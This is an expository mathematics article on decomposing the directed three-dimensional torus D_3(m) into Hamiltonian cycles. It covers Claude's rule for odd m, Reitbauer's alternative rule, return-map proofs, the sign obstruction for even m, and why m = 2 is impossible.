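# What remained open after Claude Opus 4.6's solution of Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle problem, and what has been solved since

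## The problem and what was open in March 2026

A Hamiltonian decomposition of a directed network splits all its arrows into closed loops that each visit every point exactly once. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, found a way to do this for a three-dimensional grid with wraparound whenever the side length m is odd. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on the question for several weeks. His short note *Claude’s Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) tells the story and proves that the method is correct. Knuth had also asked about even side lengths, which remained open, and the same question makes sense for many other grids. People working with AI systems settled the even side lengths in March 2026, and in September *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) extended the result to every dimension.

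### The grid and its cycles

A directed graph, or digraph, consists of vertices (points) and arcs (arrows from one vertex to another). In Knuth's digraph, the vertices are the triples ijk of whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. For m = 3 there are 27 of them, from 000 to 222, which correspond to the small cubes in a 3 × 3 × 3 block. Three arcs leave each vertex, raising i, j and k respectively by 1.

The arithmetic is mod m, so adding 1 to m − 1 gives 0. With m = 3, the arcs from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022. Because of this wraparound, three arcs enter each vertex and three leave it. The digraph has m³ vertices and 3m³ arcs, which makes 81 arcs for m = 3. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) calls this digraph D_3(m), where the 3 is the number of coordinates.

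A Hamiltonian cycle is a directed cycle that visits every vertex exactly once. In D_3(3) it takes 27 steps. A decomposition is a partition of all the arcs into Hamiltonian cycles. Three arcs leave each vertex and each cycle uses one of them, so a decomposition of D_3(m) has exactly three cycles of m³ arcs each.

Finding a single Hamiltonian cycle in this digraph is easy. Claude wrote one down in its fourth attempt, and Knuth recognised it as the classical "modular m-ary Gray code", which he had described in an earlier book. More generally, as Park recounts, Curran and Witte had proved that every product of three or more directed cycles has a Hamiltonian cycle, whatever the lengths. A product of three directed cycles is a grid of this kind, possibly with unequal sides. The hard part is splitting the remaining arcs, two from each vertex, into two more Hamiltonian cycles that together use every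 one of them. The arcs left over from the Gray code were too rigid for Claude to use.

It is convenient to build all three cycles at once, with a rule that states, at each vertex, which coordinate each cycle raises next. The rule sorts the arcs into three classes, or colours, which usually carry the numbers 0, 1 and 2. There are six ways to hand out three directions to three colours at one vertex, so D_3(3) alone admits 6²⁷ assignments, about 10²¹. Nearly all of them fail, and they can fail in two ways:

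- Two arcs of one colour may run into the same vertex. If colour 0 raises i at 000 and raises j at 120, both arcs end at 100 (for m = 3). Some other vertex then has no incoming arc of colour 0, and the colour cannot be a Hamiltonian cycle.
- Each colour may enter and leave every vertex exactly once and still break up into several short cycles. This happens with the most obvious rule, under which colour 0 always raises i, colour 1 always raises j and colour 2 always raises k. From 000, colour 0 goes to 100, to 200 and straight back to 000. Each colour consists of m² separate cycles of length m.

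### Knuth's question and the early evidence

Knuth asked for a general decomposition of D_3(m) into three directed cycles of length m³, for all m greater than 2. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had proved in 1982 that no such decomposition exists for m = 2.

The question came up while Knuth was drafting material on Hamiltonian cycles in digraphs for a later part of *The Art of Computer Programming*, his many-volume reference work on algorithms. He had solved the case m = 3, by hand according to *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a lecture Knuth gave in December 2026. He then asked for a generalisation in the answer to an exercise, where he often leaves research questions. In *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (Knuth, 2025), the public draft of the relevant section, he lists several exercises whose answers contain unsolved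 questions and asks readers to write in if they can solve any. One exercise in that draft, much like the grid problem, is to find three Hamiltonian cycles that together contain every edge of a certain undirected graph with 64 vertices.

Filip Stappers, a friend of Knuth's who had also commented on the draft, took up the grid question and found decompositions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. The largest of these digraphs has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs. Knuth concluded that decompositions very probably exist for every m above 2. That seems fair, though the evidence is limited, because each computer solution settles only its own m and need not show a pattern that carries over to the next. Seven of Stappers's thirteen values are even, so when Knuth later described even m as open, he already had good reason to think that solutions existed. He still lacked a construction that covers infinitely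 many even m, together with a proof.

### Claude's rule

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own wording and told it to record each experiment before starting the next. The rule that came out of this depends on the coordinate sum s = i + j + k mod m. The vertices with a given value of s form a layer (Knuth's note has "fiber"), and since every arc raises one coordinate by 1, every arc leads from one layer to the next. Within a layer, the rule needs to know one more thing about the vertex:

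| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m − 1 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i ≠ m − 1 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so the three colours together use each arc exactly once. Whether each colour is a single cycle is much less obvious from the table. For m = 3 one can simply follow the arcs. Starting from 000, where s = 0 and j is not 2, colour 0 raises k and moves to 001. There s = 1 and i is not 2, so it raises j and moves to 011. Continuing in this way gives the first line below, and the other two colours give the second and third:

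- Colour 0 (a cycle that Knuth also prints): 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021; then, with i = 1, 121, 101, 111, 112, 122, 102, 100, 110, 120; then, with i = 2, 220, 221, 201, 202, 200, 210, 211, 212, 222; then, with i = 0 again, 022, 002, and back to 000.
- Colour 1: 000, 010, 110, 111, 121, 221, 222, 202, 002, 012, 022, 122, 120, 100, 200, 201, 211, 011, 021, 001, 101, 102, 112, 212, 210, 220, 020, and back to 000.
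- Colour 2: 000, 100, 101, 201, 001, 002, 102, 202, 212, 012, 112, 110, 210, 010, 011, 111, 211, 221, 021, 022, 020, 120, 121, 122, 222, 220, 200, and back to 000.

Each line contains all 27 vertices, and no vertex has the same successor in two lines. For instance, the successors of 121 in the three lines are 101, 221 and 122.

Claude reached the rule in 31 recorded explorations over about an hour. It introduced the layers in the fifteenth. In the thirtieth, it went back to a solution from an earlier randomised search and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on a single coordinate. In the last, it turned this observation into a short Python program, which gave valid decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then ran the program for every odd m up to 101 without a failure, and Knuth proved that the rule works for all odd m.

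### What each revision of the note left open

Knuth dated his note 28 February 2026 and revised it several times over the following weeks. The revisions differ on the status of even m.

In the revision of 2 March, Knuth wrote, "This decomposition problem remains open for even values of m." Claude had reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but found no way to generalise them. After the odd case was done, Stappers asked it to continue with even m. It got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs properly, so he stopped the session. Two lines of the program printed in this revision lack a closing parenthesis, so a later revision is a better source for running the code.

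The revision of 6 March keeps the sentence about even m unchanged, but postscripts that Knuth added after the appendix report that the even case was solved. On 3 March Stappers could produce solutions for even m quickly, but only with a new search for each one. On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a correspondent in Singapore, had a program for even m ≥ 8 that had passed every test, but he had no proof. In the last postscript Knuth wrote, "The problem for even values of m is no longer in doubt!" By then Ho had sent a paper by GPT-5.4 Pro (2026), *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles*, which proves the program's rule, and Keston Aquino-Michaels had sent a simpler construction for even m. Ho's rule begins at m = 8, and Stappers's computer solutions already covered m = 4 and m = 6.

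In the revision of 16 March, Knuth corrected a misprint in the appendix, where the condition for the middle layers had read 0 < s < m + 1 instead of 0 < s < m − 1, and changed the credit for one contribution. He left the mathematics unchanged, along with the sentence that calls even m open. At least one later revision exists, dated 14 April 2026. Park cites it in the September paper for its account of constructions in three dimensions.

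Knuth apparently chose to add each new development at the end of the note and leave the earlier text in place. In *Recent News* on his website, Knuth (2026) calls the note an "unpublication", and it would be unreasonable to hold it to the standard of a journal article. But a reader who has the 2 March text, or who has a later version and stops at the end of the main story, will wrongly conclude that the case of even m is unsolved.

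Other pages have repeated that conclusion. Formal Conjectures is a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its entry on the problem, Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, lists the odd case as known and m = 2 as impossible, but it still listed even m > 2 as open on 25 May 2026, eleven weeks after Knuth had reported the solution. Apart from a reference for the impossibility of m = 2, the entry cites only Knuth's note, so it most likely follows the note's early text. Its "open" label is not evidence of a flaw in the even-m proofs. Park, who had an independent proof for all m ≥ 3 in March, correctly credits the revised note with recording solutions of the even case.

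### Questions outside the note

By 6 March, the existence question was settled for every m above 2 in three dimensions with equal sides. Knuth ended that revision by asking readers to work on further ideas with one another rather than with him, because he had a book to finish. The note does not cover any more general version of the problem, and three such versions are natural.

The first is to add dimensions. Let D_d(m) be the digraph whose vertices are d-tuples of integers mod m. From each vertex, one arc per coordinate raises that coordinate by 1. The counting argument from three dimensions also shows that a decomposition of D_d(m) needs exactly d Hamiltonian cycles. In two dimensions, one colour raises the first coordinate when the coordinate sum is 0 and the second otherwise, and the other colour does the reverse. Park shows in a few lines that this works for every m ≥ 2. In four dimensions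 there are 24 ways to assign the directions to the colours at each vertex, and nothing in Claude's table suggests what a fourth colour should do.

The sides can also differ, so that i runs mod one number, j mod another and k mod a third. This undermines the layers that Claude's rule uses. In a grid with sides 3 and 4, stepping from 2 to 0 in the first coordinate lowers the sum by 2, while stepping from 3 to 0 in the second lowers it by 3. Both steps would have to count as +1, and no modulus greater than 1 allows that. In general, the layers work only modulo a common divisor of all the sides. Park also notes that the 3 × 4 directed grid has no Hamiltonian cycle, so no method can decompose it into such cycles.

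Finally, one can change the steps. D_3(m) is a Cayley digraph, meaning that its vertices are the elements of a group (here, triples under addition mod m) and each arc adds one of a fixed list of elements to the current vertex. Other lists, such as those with steps that raise two coordinates together, give other digraphs on the same m³ vertices, and other groups give still more. For each digraph, one can ask whether the arcs split into Hamiltonian cycles. Knuth's proof, which follows particular coordinates through particular layers, does not carry over to them directly.

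## How to check that a decomposition works for every m

Following the arcs one by one, as in the 27-step lists for Claude's rule, checks a rule for only one value of m. A rule for all odd m describes infinitely many digraphs, so checking it requires a proof for general m. The layers make such a proof possible. Knuth, Park and *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* all use the same reduction, from a question about m³ vertices to one about m² vertices.

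### The layer and return-map test

Layer 0 contains the vertices whose coordinates add up to 0 mod m. There are m² of them, because i and j can take any values and k must then equal −i − j mod m. Every arc leads to the next layer, so a path that starts in layer 0 and follows one colour first returns there after exactly m steps. The colour's return map sends each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex where the path from it returns.

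To check a rule, one shows three things:

1. At each vertex, the three colours together use each direction exactly once.
2. Each colour maps each layer one-to-one onto the next.
3. The return map of each colour on layer 0 is a single cycle of length m².

These checks are enough to prove that the decomposition works. By step 1, every arc has exactly one colour, so it remains to show that each colour is a Hamiltonian cycle. By step 2, each colour has one arc into and one arc out of every vertex, so it consists of separate cycles that together visit every vertex. Each of these cycles runs through the layers in order, so it visits layer 0 once every m steps, and its successive visits there form one cycle of the return map. The colour therefore has exactly as many cycles as its return map, and each is m times as long. If the return map is a single cycle of length m², the colour is a single cycle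 of length m³, which is the number of vertices.

Conversely, every Hamiltonian decomposition passes all three steps, so a rule that fails any step at some m does not work for that m.

Step 1 is easy to forget when the individual cycles look good. In its twenty-seventh exploration, Claude took the Gray-code cycle and rotated the roles of the coordinates to get two more. All three were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9, so each passed steps 2 and 3. But at 3(m − 1) of the m³ vertices, at least two of the cycles used the same arc. For m = 9 that is only 24 of the 729 vertices, and Claude could not remove the overlaps.

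The obvious rule, under which each colour always raises its own coordinate, passes steps 1 and 2 for every m. It fails step 3 because its return maps send every vertex of layer 0 to itself.

Step 2 follows from step 3. Suppose a colour sends two vertices of some layer to the same vertex, and take the first such layer, counting from layer 0. All earlier layer maps are one-to-one, so the two vertices lie on paths from different vertices of layer 0. Once these paths merge they stay together, so the return map sends two different vertices to the same place, which a single cycle cannot do. Park proves this in the March paper and uses it for a rule whose layer maps are awkward to check directly. Step 2 is still worth doing separately when it is easy, because a failure there shows where a rule goes wrong. Without step 2, you can also tell little about the structure of a failed colour from the number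 of cycles in its return map.

### Counting the cycles of a return map

Step 3 is usually the hard one. It becomes simple arithmetic when the return map has the form

(i, j) → (i + a(j), j + d),

where d is a fixed number and the amount a(j) added to i depends only on j. Park compares the map to a clock with a carry. The coordinate j is the clock, which advances by the same amount at every return, and i collects the carries.

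Suppose first that d is a unit mod m, meaning that it has no factor in common with m. The clock then takes each of its m values once every m returns, and over those m returns i changes by the total A = a(0) + a(1) + … + a(m − 1), wherever the clock started. The map can come back to its starting vertex only after a whole number k of these rounds, and it does so when kA ≡ 0 (mod m). The smallest such positive k is m/gcd(A, m), where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Every cycle therefore has length m²/gcd(A, m), and there are gcd(A, m) cycles. The return map is a single cycle exactly when A is also a unit.

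If d is not a unit, the clock values split into several loops, and one has to add up the carries around each loop. A lemma in Park's September paper covers this case too. It shows that a loop of L clock values with total carry A gives gcd(A, m) cycles, each of length mL/gcd(A, m).

### Reitbauer's rule

Maximilian Reitbauer found a rule for odd m that is well suited to a full check, because the direction depends only on j and on s = i + j + k mod m. Knuth thinks it is probably the simplest rule to compute among all those possible, and it is one of 760 similar rules that he counted. Reitbauer told Knuth that he arrived at the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* gives the proof.

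| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m − 1 | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | none | i | j | k |
| s = m − 1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | j ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

Step 1 holds because each row of the table contains i, j and k once.

For step 2, picture a layer as an m × m square of pairs (i, j), with one row for each value of j. There is no need to track k, since i, j and s determine it. Raising i moves a vertex one place along its row. Raising j moves it to the next row, and raising k leaves the pair (i, j) unchanged. The table shows that, on any one layer, a colour either raises j everywhere or raises it nowhere. If it raises j everywhere, all the rows move up together. If it raises j nowhere, it chooses between i and k according to j alone, so each row either shifts by one place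 as a whole or stays put. Both kinds of move are one-to-one, for even m as well as odd m. (A choice between i and j would be more dangerous. If row 2 moved up to row 3 while row 3 merely shifted along itself, two sets of vertices would land in row 3.)

Step 3 requires the three return maps. To find each one, we start at a vertex (i, j) of layer 0 and follow the corresponding colour for m steps: one from layer 0, then m − 2 from the middle layers, then one from layer m − 1.

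**Colour 0.** If j is not m − 1, the colour raises i on layer 0 and on all m − 2 middle layers. That makes m − 1 times, which is the same as lowering i by 1. On the last layer it raises j. If j = m − 1, the colour raises k on layer 0, so it raises i only m − 2 times, which lowers i by 2, and j goes from m − 1 to 0. The return map is

- (i, j) → (i − 1, j + 1) if j ≠ m − 1,
- (i, j) → (i − 2, 0) if j = m − 1.

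The clock step is 1, which is a unit for every m. In m − 1 of every m returns, i falls by 1, and in the other it falls by 2, so the total change is −(m − 1) − 2 = −m − 1, or −1 mod m. This is also a unit, so colour 0 is a Hamiltonian cycle whether m is odd or even.

**Colour 2.** On layer 0 the colour always raises j. On the middle layers it raises k, which leaves (i, j) alone. On the last layer it raises i unless the current value of j is 0. By then j has already gone up by 1, so the exception applies to vertices that started with j = m − 1. The return map is

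- (i, j) → (i + 1, j + 1) if j ≠ m − 1,
- (i, j) → (i, 0) if j = m − 1.

The clock step is again 1. Over m returns, i increases by 1 on all but one of them, for a total of m − 1, which is −1 mod m. Colour 2 is therefore also a Hamiltonian cycle for every m ≥ 3.

**Colour 1.** On layer 0 the colour raises i if j = m − 1 and otherwise raises k. On the middle layers it raises j m − 2 times, which lowers j by 2 modulo m. On the last layer it raises i if j is now 0, meaning j was originally 2, and otherwise raises k. So the return map sends j to j − 2, and it raises i by 1 if j = 2 and by 1 if j = m − 1. For m = 3 these two conditions coincide, and i goes up by 2. For example, starting from 021, the colour raises i to reach 121, then j to reach 101, then i again to reach 201, so (i, j) goes from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

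Here the clock step is −2, which is a unit only if m is odd. Then j takes every value once in m returns, while i gains 2 in total. Since 2 is also a unit for odd m, the return map is a single cycle. For m = 5, the first five returns from (0, 0) go to (0, 3), (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Each further five returns add 2 to i, leading to (4, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) and finally back to (0, 0), when all 25 vertices of layer 0 have been visited.

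If m is even, subtracting 2 never turns an even j into an odd one, so colour 1 cannot be a single cycle. The even values of j form one loop of the clock and the odd values form another, each with m/2 values. For m ≥ 4, the even loop contains j = 2 and the odd loop contains j = m − 1, so i increases by exactly 1 on each loop. By Park's lemma, each loop gives one cycle of length m²/2 on layer 0. Colour 1 therefore consists of exactly two cycles, each visiting half of the m³ vertices. For m = 4, the returns from (0, 0) run through (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2) before returning to (0, 0), visiting 8 of the 16 vertices of layer 0.

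| Colour | Change in j at each return | Change in i over m returns | Single cycle for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | every m ≥ 3 |
| 1 | −2 | +2 (if m is odd) | odd m only |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | every m ≥ 3 |

The return maps and totals agree with those in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, including the special case m = 3 for colour 1, but the published argument finishes a little differently. For colours 0 and 2, replacing i by i + j and i − j respectively turns both return maps into the same counter, in which j goes up by 1 at each return and the new coordinate goes down by 1 whenever j wraps around. For colour 1, if t returns lead back to the start, the change in j shows that 2t is a multiple of m, and so is t because m is odd. The change in i then shows in the same way that t is a multiple of m².

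The theorem is correct, but its published proof has one gap. The lemma about return maps assumes that each colour has exactly one arc into every vertex, but before applying it the note checks only that every step raises s by 1. That check is not enough, because every arc in the digraph raises s by 1, even when a rule sends two vertices to the same vertex. The gap can be filled by the row argument above, or by Park's result that the layer maps are one-to-one whenever the return map is.

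### What finite tests can show

Stappers ran Claude's program successfully for the 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101. The largest digraph, for m = 101, has 1,030,301 vertices. If the program and the computer worked properly, each run proves that the rule works for that m, but the 50 runs together don't prove that it works for m = 103.

The clock argument shows how a rule could pass all of these tests and still fail. Suppose a colour had a clock step of 1 and a total carry of 103. Since 103 is prime, it has no common factor with any odd m up to 101, so the colour would form a single cycle for each of those m. At m = 103 the total would be 0 modulo m, and the return map would break into 103 cycles. A rule as short as Claude's is unlikely to involve a number like that, and Knuth considered Stappers's confidence reasonable. But only a proof can rule it out, for example by working out the return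 maps for a general m.

Failures at small values of m are much more common. Knuth gives an example of a Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(3) whose extension fails at m = 5. He extends it to larger odd m by treating all the middle values alike. For each of i, j and s, 0 stays 0, m − 1 becomes 2, and anything in between becomes 1. The three new values determine a vertex of D_3(3), and the extension raises the same coordinate that the original cycle raises there. At the vertex 301 with m = 5, for example, i = 3 becomes 1, j = 0 stays 0, and s = 4 becomes 2. The matching vertex of D_3(3) is 101, since its last coordinate must make the sum 2.

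Knuth applies this to the Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(3) that comes first in dictionary order. That cycle visits the nine vertices with i = 0, then the nine with i = 1, then the nine with i = 2. But when it is extended to m = 5, the path from 000 returns to 000 after 75 steps instead of 125.

The failure begins in the slice i = 1. In D_3(3), the cycle leaves this slice at 110, the only vertex there at which it raises i. In D_3(5), three vertices of the slice match 110 (112, 121 and 130), so the path can leave at any of them. It enters the slice at 140 and leaves at 121 after visiting only 10 of the 25 vertices. It visits 5 vertices with i = 2, 10 with i = 3, and all 25 with each of i = 0 and i = 4, for a total of 75. In layer 0 it visits only 15 of the 25 vertices, so it fails step 3.

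The extension also fails step 2. Three arcs lead out of the slice i = 1 but only one leads in, so some of its vertices have no incoming arc. Elsewhere, vertex 433 has two incoming arcs, from 333 and 423. Neither problem appears at m = 3, because there is only one middle value and therefore only one arc leading out.

Of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles of D_3(3), Knuth found that 1,012 extend to Hamiltonian cycles for m = 5. Of those, 996 also extend to m = 7, and the other 16 do not. He reports that the 996 extend to every odd m.

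This last result means that testing m = 3, 5 and 7 is enough for any rule that depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something else. If such a rule gives a decomposition for those three values, then each of its colours comes from one of the 996 cycles, so the rule works for all odd m. Claude's rule has this form, so in hindsight the first three of Stappers's 50 runs were enough. But this conclusion relies on the general statement about the 996 cycles, which no number of test runs could have established. Knuth states it in his note without printing a proof for all 996.

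There may be no such shortcut for rules with other kinds of conditions. In the March paper, Park describes a preliminary rule for even m that works at m = 6 and m = 8. At m = 10, and at every larger m that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6, one of its colours no longer forms a single cycle. Testing only m = 6 and m = 8 would not have revealed this failure.

Park also uses a finite check as part of a proof. For m = 4, he prints a table of the directions at all 64 vertices, and following each colour for 64 steps proves that case. For even m from 6 upwards, he uses programs to compare his return-map formulas with the actual paths at particular values of m, which is a good way to catch algebra mistakes and misprints. He states that these computations are not part of the proof. That proof, like a machine-checked one in Lean, has to cover all the values of m at once.

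## Why rules for odd m fail when m is even

When m is even, Claude's rule and Reitbauer's rule still pass steps 1 and 2 of the test, but they fail step 3 because at least one colour breaks up into several cycles.

### Claude's rule at m = 4

Colour 0 of Claude's rule raises i only at vertices with s = 0 and j = m − 1. For odd m it therefore visits all m² vertices with i = 0 in one stretch, then all those with i = 1, and so on. For m = 4, each stretch ought to contain 16 vertices. The path enters the vertices with i = 0 at 032 and continues as follows:

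032, 002, 012, 013, 010, 020, 030, 031.

At 031, s = 0 and j = 3, so the colour's rule raises i and the path moves to 131. The path therefore leaves the vertices with i = 0 after visiting 8 of the 16. The other eight form a separate cycle: 000, 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033, 003, and back to 000.

While i = 0, colour 0 raises k twice between visits to layer 0, once on layer 0 and once on layer m − 1. Its path can leave i = 0 only from layer 0 when k = 1, because j is then m − 1. If m is odd, repeatedly adding 2 takes k through every residue mod m, with 1 last. At this step, Knuth's proof for colour 0 uses the assumption that m is odd. If m is even, k has the same parity at every visit to layer 0. The path that enters from another value of i arrives there with k odd and reaches k = 1, but the layer-0 vertices with k even never lead to k = 1 and lie on a separate cycle of length m²/2. For every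 other value of i, the path still visits all m² vertices. Colour 0 therefore has exactly two cycles, of lengths 8 and 56 when m = 4.

The other two colours split into more cycles. The return map of colour 1 lowers i by 2 and raises j by 1, or by 2 if i = 2. When m is even, the odd values of i form one loop that raises j by m/2 in total, which gives m/2 cycles. The even values form another loop that raises j by m/2 + 1 in total, which gives one more cycle if m is divisible by 4 and two more otherwise. Under colour 2, the odd values of i form a closed loop on layer 0 for each j other than m − 1, and the remaining vertices form two more cycles, for a total of m + 1.

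Claude had already seen this dependence on parity in its twenty-first exploration, well before it had the rule. It tried a zigzag pattern on every layer except layer 0, and the approach looked promising only for odd m.

### Reitbauer's rule and the cycle excess

Reitbauer's rule comes much closer to working for even m. Its return maps show that only colour 1 fails, splitting into two cycles of length m³/2 according to the parity of j on layer 0.

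An assignment's cycle excess, which Park defines as the total number of cycles across all colours minus the number of colours, measures how far the assignment is from a decomposition. It is zero exactly when every colour is a single cycle. Reitbauer's rule has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 cycles at every even m ≥ 4, so its excess is 1.

The table compares four assignments at even m. The last is a rule from Park's March paper that solves every odd m. Park shows that when m is even, two of the rule's colours stay Hamiltonian and the third splits into m + 2 cycles.

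| Assignment | Colour 0 | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Excess at m = 4 | Excess at m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour raises its own coordinate | m² | m² | m² | 45 | 105 |
| Claude's rule | 2 | m/2 + 1 or m/2 + 2 | m + 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Reitbauer's rule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Park's rule for odd m | 1 | 1 | m + 2 | 5 | 7 |

Every excess in the table is odd, and trading arcs between two colours can never make it even. So trading a few arcs between colour 1 and another colour cannot repair an excess of 1, even if it joins the two halves of colour 1.

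### The sign obstruction

The proof uses the sign of a permutation. Any permutation of a finite set can be written as a sequence of swaps of two elements. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is either always even, in which case the sign is +1, or always odd, in which case the sign is −1. Signs multiply when one permutation follows another. A cycle of length L can be written as L − 1 swaps, so a permutation of N elements with c cycles has sign +1 if N − c is even and −1 if it is odd.

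A colour with one arc into and one arc out of each vertex defines a permutation of the m³ vertices, which sends each vertex to the vertex its outgoing arc points to. Suppose m is even.

- If each colour always raises its own coordinate, it has m² cycles. Since m³ − m² is even, each colour has sign +1, and the product of the three signs is +1.
- A Hamiltonian cycle is a single cycle on m³ vertices. Since m³ − 1 is odd, its sign is −1, and three Hamiltonian cycles have sign product (−1)³ = −1.

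Two colours, say 0 and 1, can exchange their outgoing arcs at every vertex of some set X. The exchange is valid, meaning each colour still has exactly one arc into every vertex, when both colours' arcs from X lead to the same set of vertices. Graph theorists call such an exchange a Kempe swap.

For example, suppose m = 4, each colour initially raises its own coordinate, and X consists of 000, 130, 220 and 310. Colour 0 leads from these vertices to 100, 230, 320 and 010, in that order. Colour 1 leads to the same four vertices in a different order: 010, 100, 230 and 320. For each of these two colours, the exchange joins the four 4-step cycles through the vertices with k = 0 into one 16-step cycle. Both colours go from 16 cycles to 13, so the total excess falls from 45 to 39.

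For any vertex v in X, let w be the vertex that colour 1 led to from v before the exchange, and let q(v) be the vertex of X from which colour 0 led to w. The map q is a permutation of X. After the exchange, colour 0 takes v to w, where it used to take q(v), so its new map is q followed by its old map. Similarly, colour 1's new map is the inverse of q followed by colour 1's old map. Undoing a series of swaps takes the same number of swaps, so q and its inverse have the same sign. The two colours therefore either both keep their signs or both change them. The third colour is unaffected, so the product of the three signs stays the same.

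In the example, q is a cycle of length 4, so its sign is −1. The signs of colours 0 and 1 both change from +1 to −1, so the product remains +1.

Therefore, for even m, no sequence of valid two-colour exchanges leads from the obvious assignment to a Hamiltonian decomposition. Park proved this in the March paper, and the September paper restates it in terms of cycle excess. For even m in three dimensions, a sign product of +1 means that the excess is odd, so any assignment reached by such exchanges has an excess of at least 1. Reitbauer's rule attains this minimum.

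Reitbauer's rule is indeed one of these assignments. Four exchanges produce it, starting with each colour raising its own coordinate:

1. On all of layer 0, colours 1 and 2 exchange arcs.
2. On the row j = m − 1 of layer 0, colours 0 and 1 exchange arcs.
3. On all of layer m − 1, colours 0 and 1 exchange arcs.
4. On the rows j ≠ 0 of layer m − 1, colours 1 and 2 exchange arcs.

An exchange on a whole layer is always valid, because every colour maps the layer one-to-one onto the next. The exchanges in steps 2 and 4 are also valid, because the two colours involved raise i and k, and both send each row to the same set of vertices. Claude's rule arises in the same way, from exchanges on rows of constant j in layer 0 and on columns of constant i in the other layers. The sign argument therefore rules out both rules at every even m without calculating return maps, which are needed only to find which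 colours fail and how many cycles they have.

For odd m, the obstruction disappears. A Hamiltonian cycle is then a product of m³ − 1 swaps, an even number, so its sign is +1. The sign product of a decomposition is therefore +1, the same as for the obvious assignment, and two-colour exchanges can turn that assignment into a decomposition. The four exchanges above do so for every odd m, and Park's rule for odd m takes five. Equal signs alone don't guarantee that exchanges will reach a decomposition, but the return maps show that these exchanges do.

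### Changes that involve three colours

Decompositions for even m do exist, but the obstruction prevents two-colour exchanges from reaching them from the obvious assignment. All such decompositions have sign product −1, including those Claude found by search for m = 4, 6 and 8.

A change that involves all three colours at once can reach a solution. At a single vertex, any reassignment of the three directions amounts to one or two trades between pairs of colours. But if the trades are made one pair at a time, some colour may temporarily have two arcs into the same vertex. That colour is then no longer a permutation, so it has no sign and the argument above does not apply. A computer search that allows invalid assignments along the way avoids the restriction for the same reason.

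Park's September paper, for example, starts from a simple assignment in which each colour uses a single direction throughout each layer, then changes the directions at 3(m − 1) vertices of one layer. At six of these vertices all three colours change direction, and at the others two colours swap directions. This composes each colour's old map with a cycle through 2m vertices. A cycle of even length has sign −1, so all three colours change sign and the product of their signs goes from +1 to −1. With suitable directions on the other layers, the three colours are Hamiltonian for every even m ≥ 4. For odd m, the same change would rule out a decomposition, because the product would be −1 and a decomposition needs +1.

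An assignment with a small excess may still need changes to many arcs. Park also starts from an assignment of excess 1, with two Hamiltonian colours and a third that consists of two cycles of length m³/2, and changes all three colours to turn it into a decomposition. For m = 4, this affects 39 of the 64 vertices. Park designed the change for use in higher dimensions, so a smaller one may well exist, but it would also have to involve all three colours.

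### Why m = 2 is impossible

Aubert and Schneider proved in 1982 that no decomposition exists for m = 2, so no method can produce one. Adding 1 to a coordinate twice mod 2 restores it, so every arc has a reverse. D_3(2) is therefore an ordinary cube with 8 vertices and 12 edges, where each edge represents two arcs, one in each direction.

Single Hamiltonian cycles do exist. The web page *Claude’s Cycles — Even m Playground* gives the cycle 000, 001, 101, 111, 011, 010, 110, 100, and back to 000. Park reports that there are twelve in all and that among any three, at least two share an arc. A short argument confirms both facts.

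A Hamiltonian cycle takes eight steps. It must change each coordinate an even number of times to return to its start, and at least twice to visit both values. So it changes one coordinate four times and the other two twice each. Suppose i changes four times. The cycle cannot use an edge in both directions, so it uses all four edges along which i changes. Every vertex lies on one of these edges, so the steps alternate between changing i and changing j or k. The other steps must change j, k, j and k in turn to visit all four pairs (j, k). Because i changes once between each of these steps and the next, both changes of j happen at one value of i and both changes of k at the other.

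In the cycle above, j changes only when i = 1, and k changes only when i = 0. There are three choices for the coordinate that changes four times, two for which of the others changes when that coordinate is 0 and which when it is 1, and two directions of travel, which gives twelve cycles.

Suppose three of these cycles together used all 24 arcs. Eight of the arcs change i, and each cycle uses either two or four of those. The only way to reach eight is 4 + 2 + 2, so i changes four times in exactly one cycle. The same is true of j and k, so each coordinate has its own cycle in which it changes four times.

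The cycle belonging to i uses all four edges along which i changes. Of these edges, the cycle belonging to j uses the two with j = b for some b, and the cycle belonging to k uses the two with k = c for some c. All three cycles therefore use the edge with j = b and k = c. That edge carries only two arcs, so two of the cycles must use the same arc.

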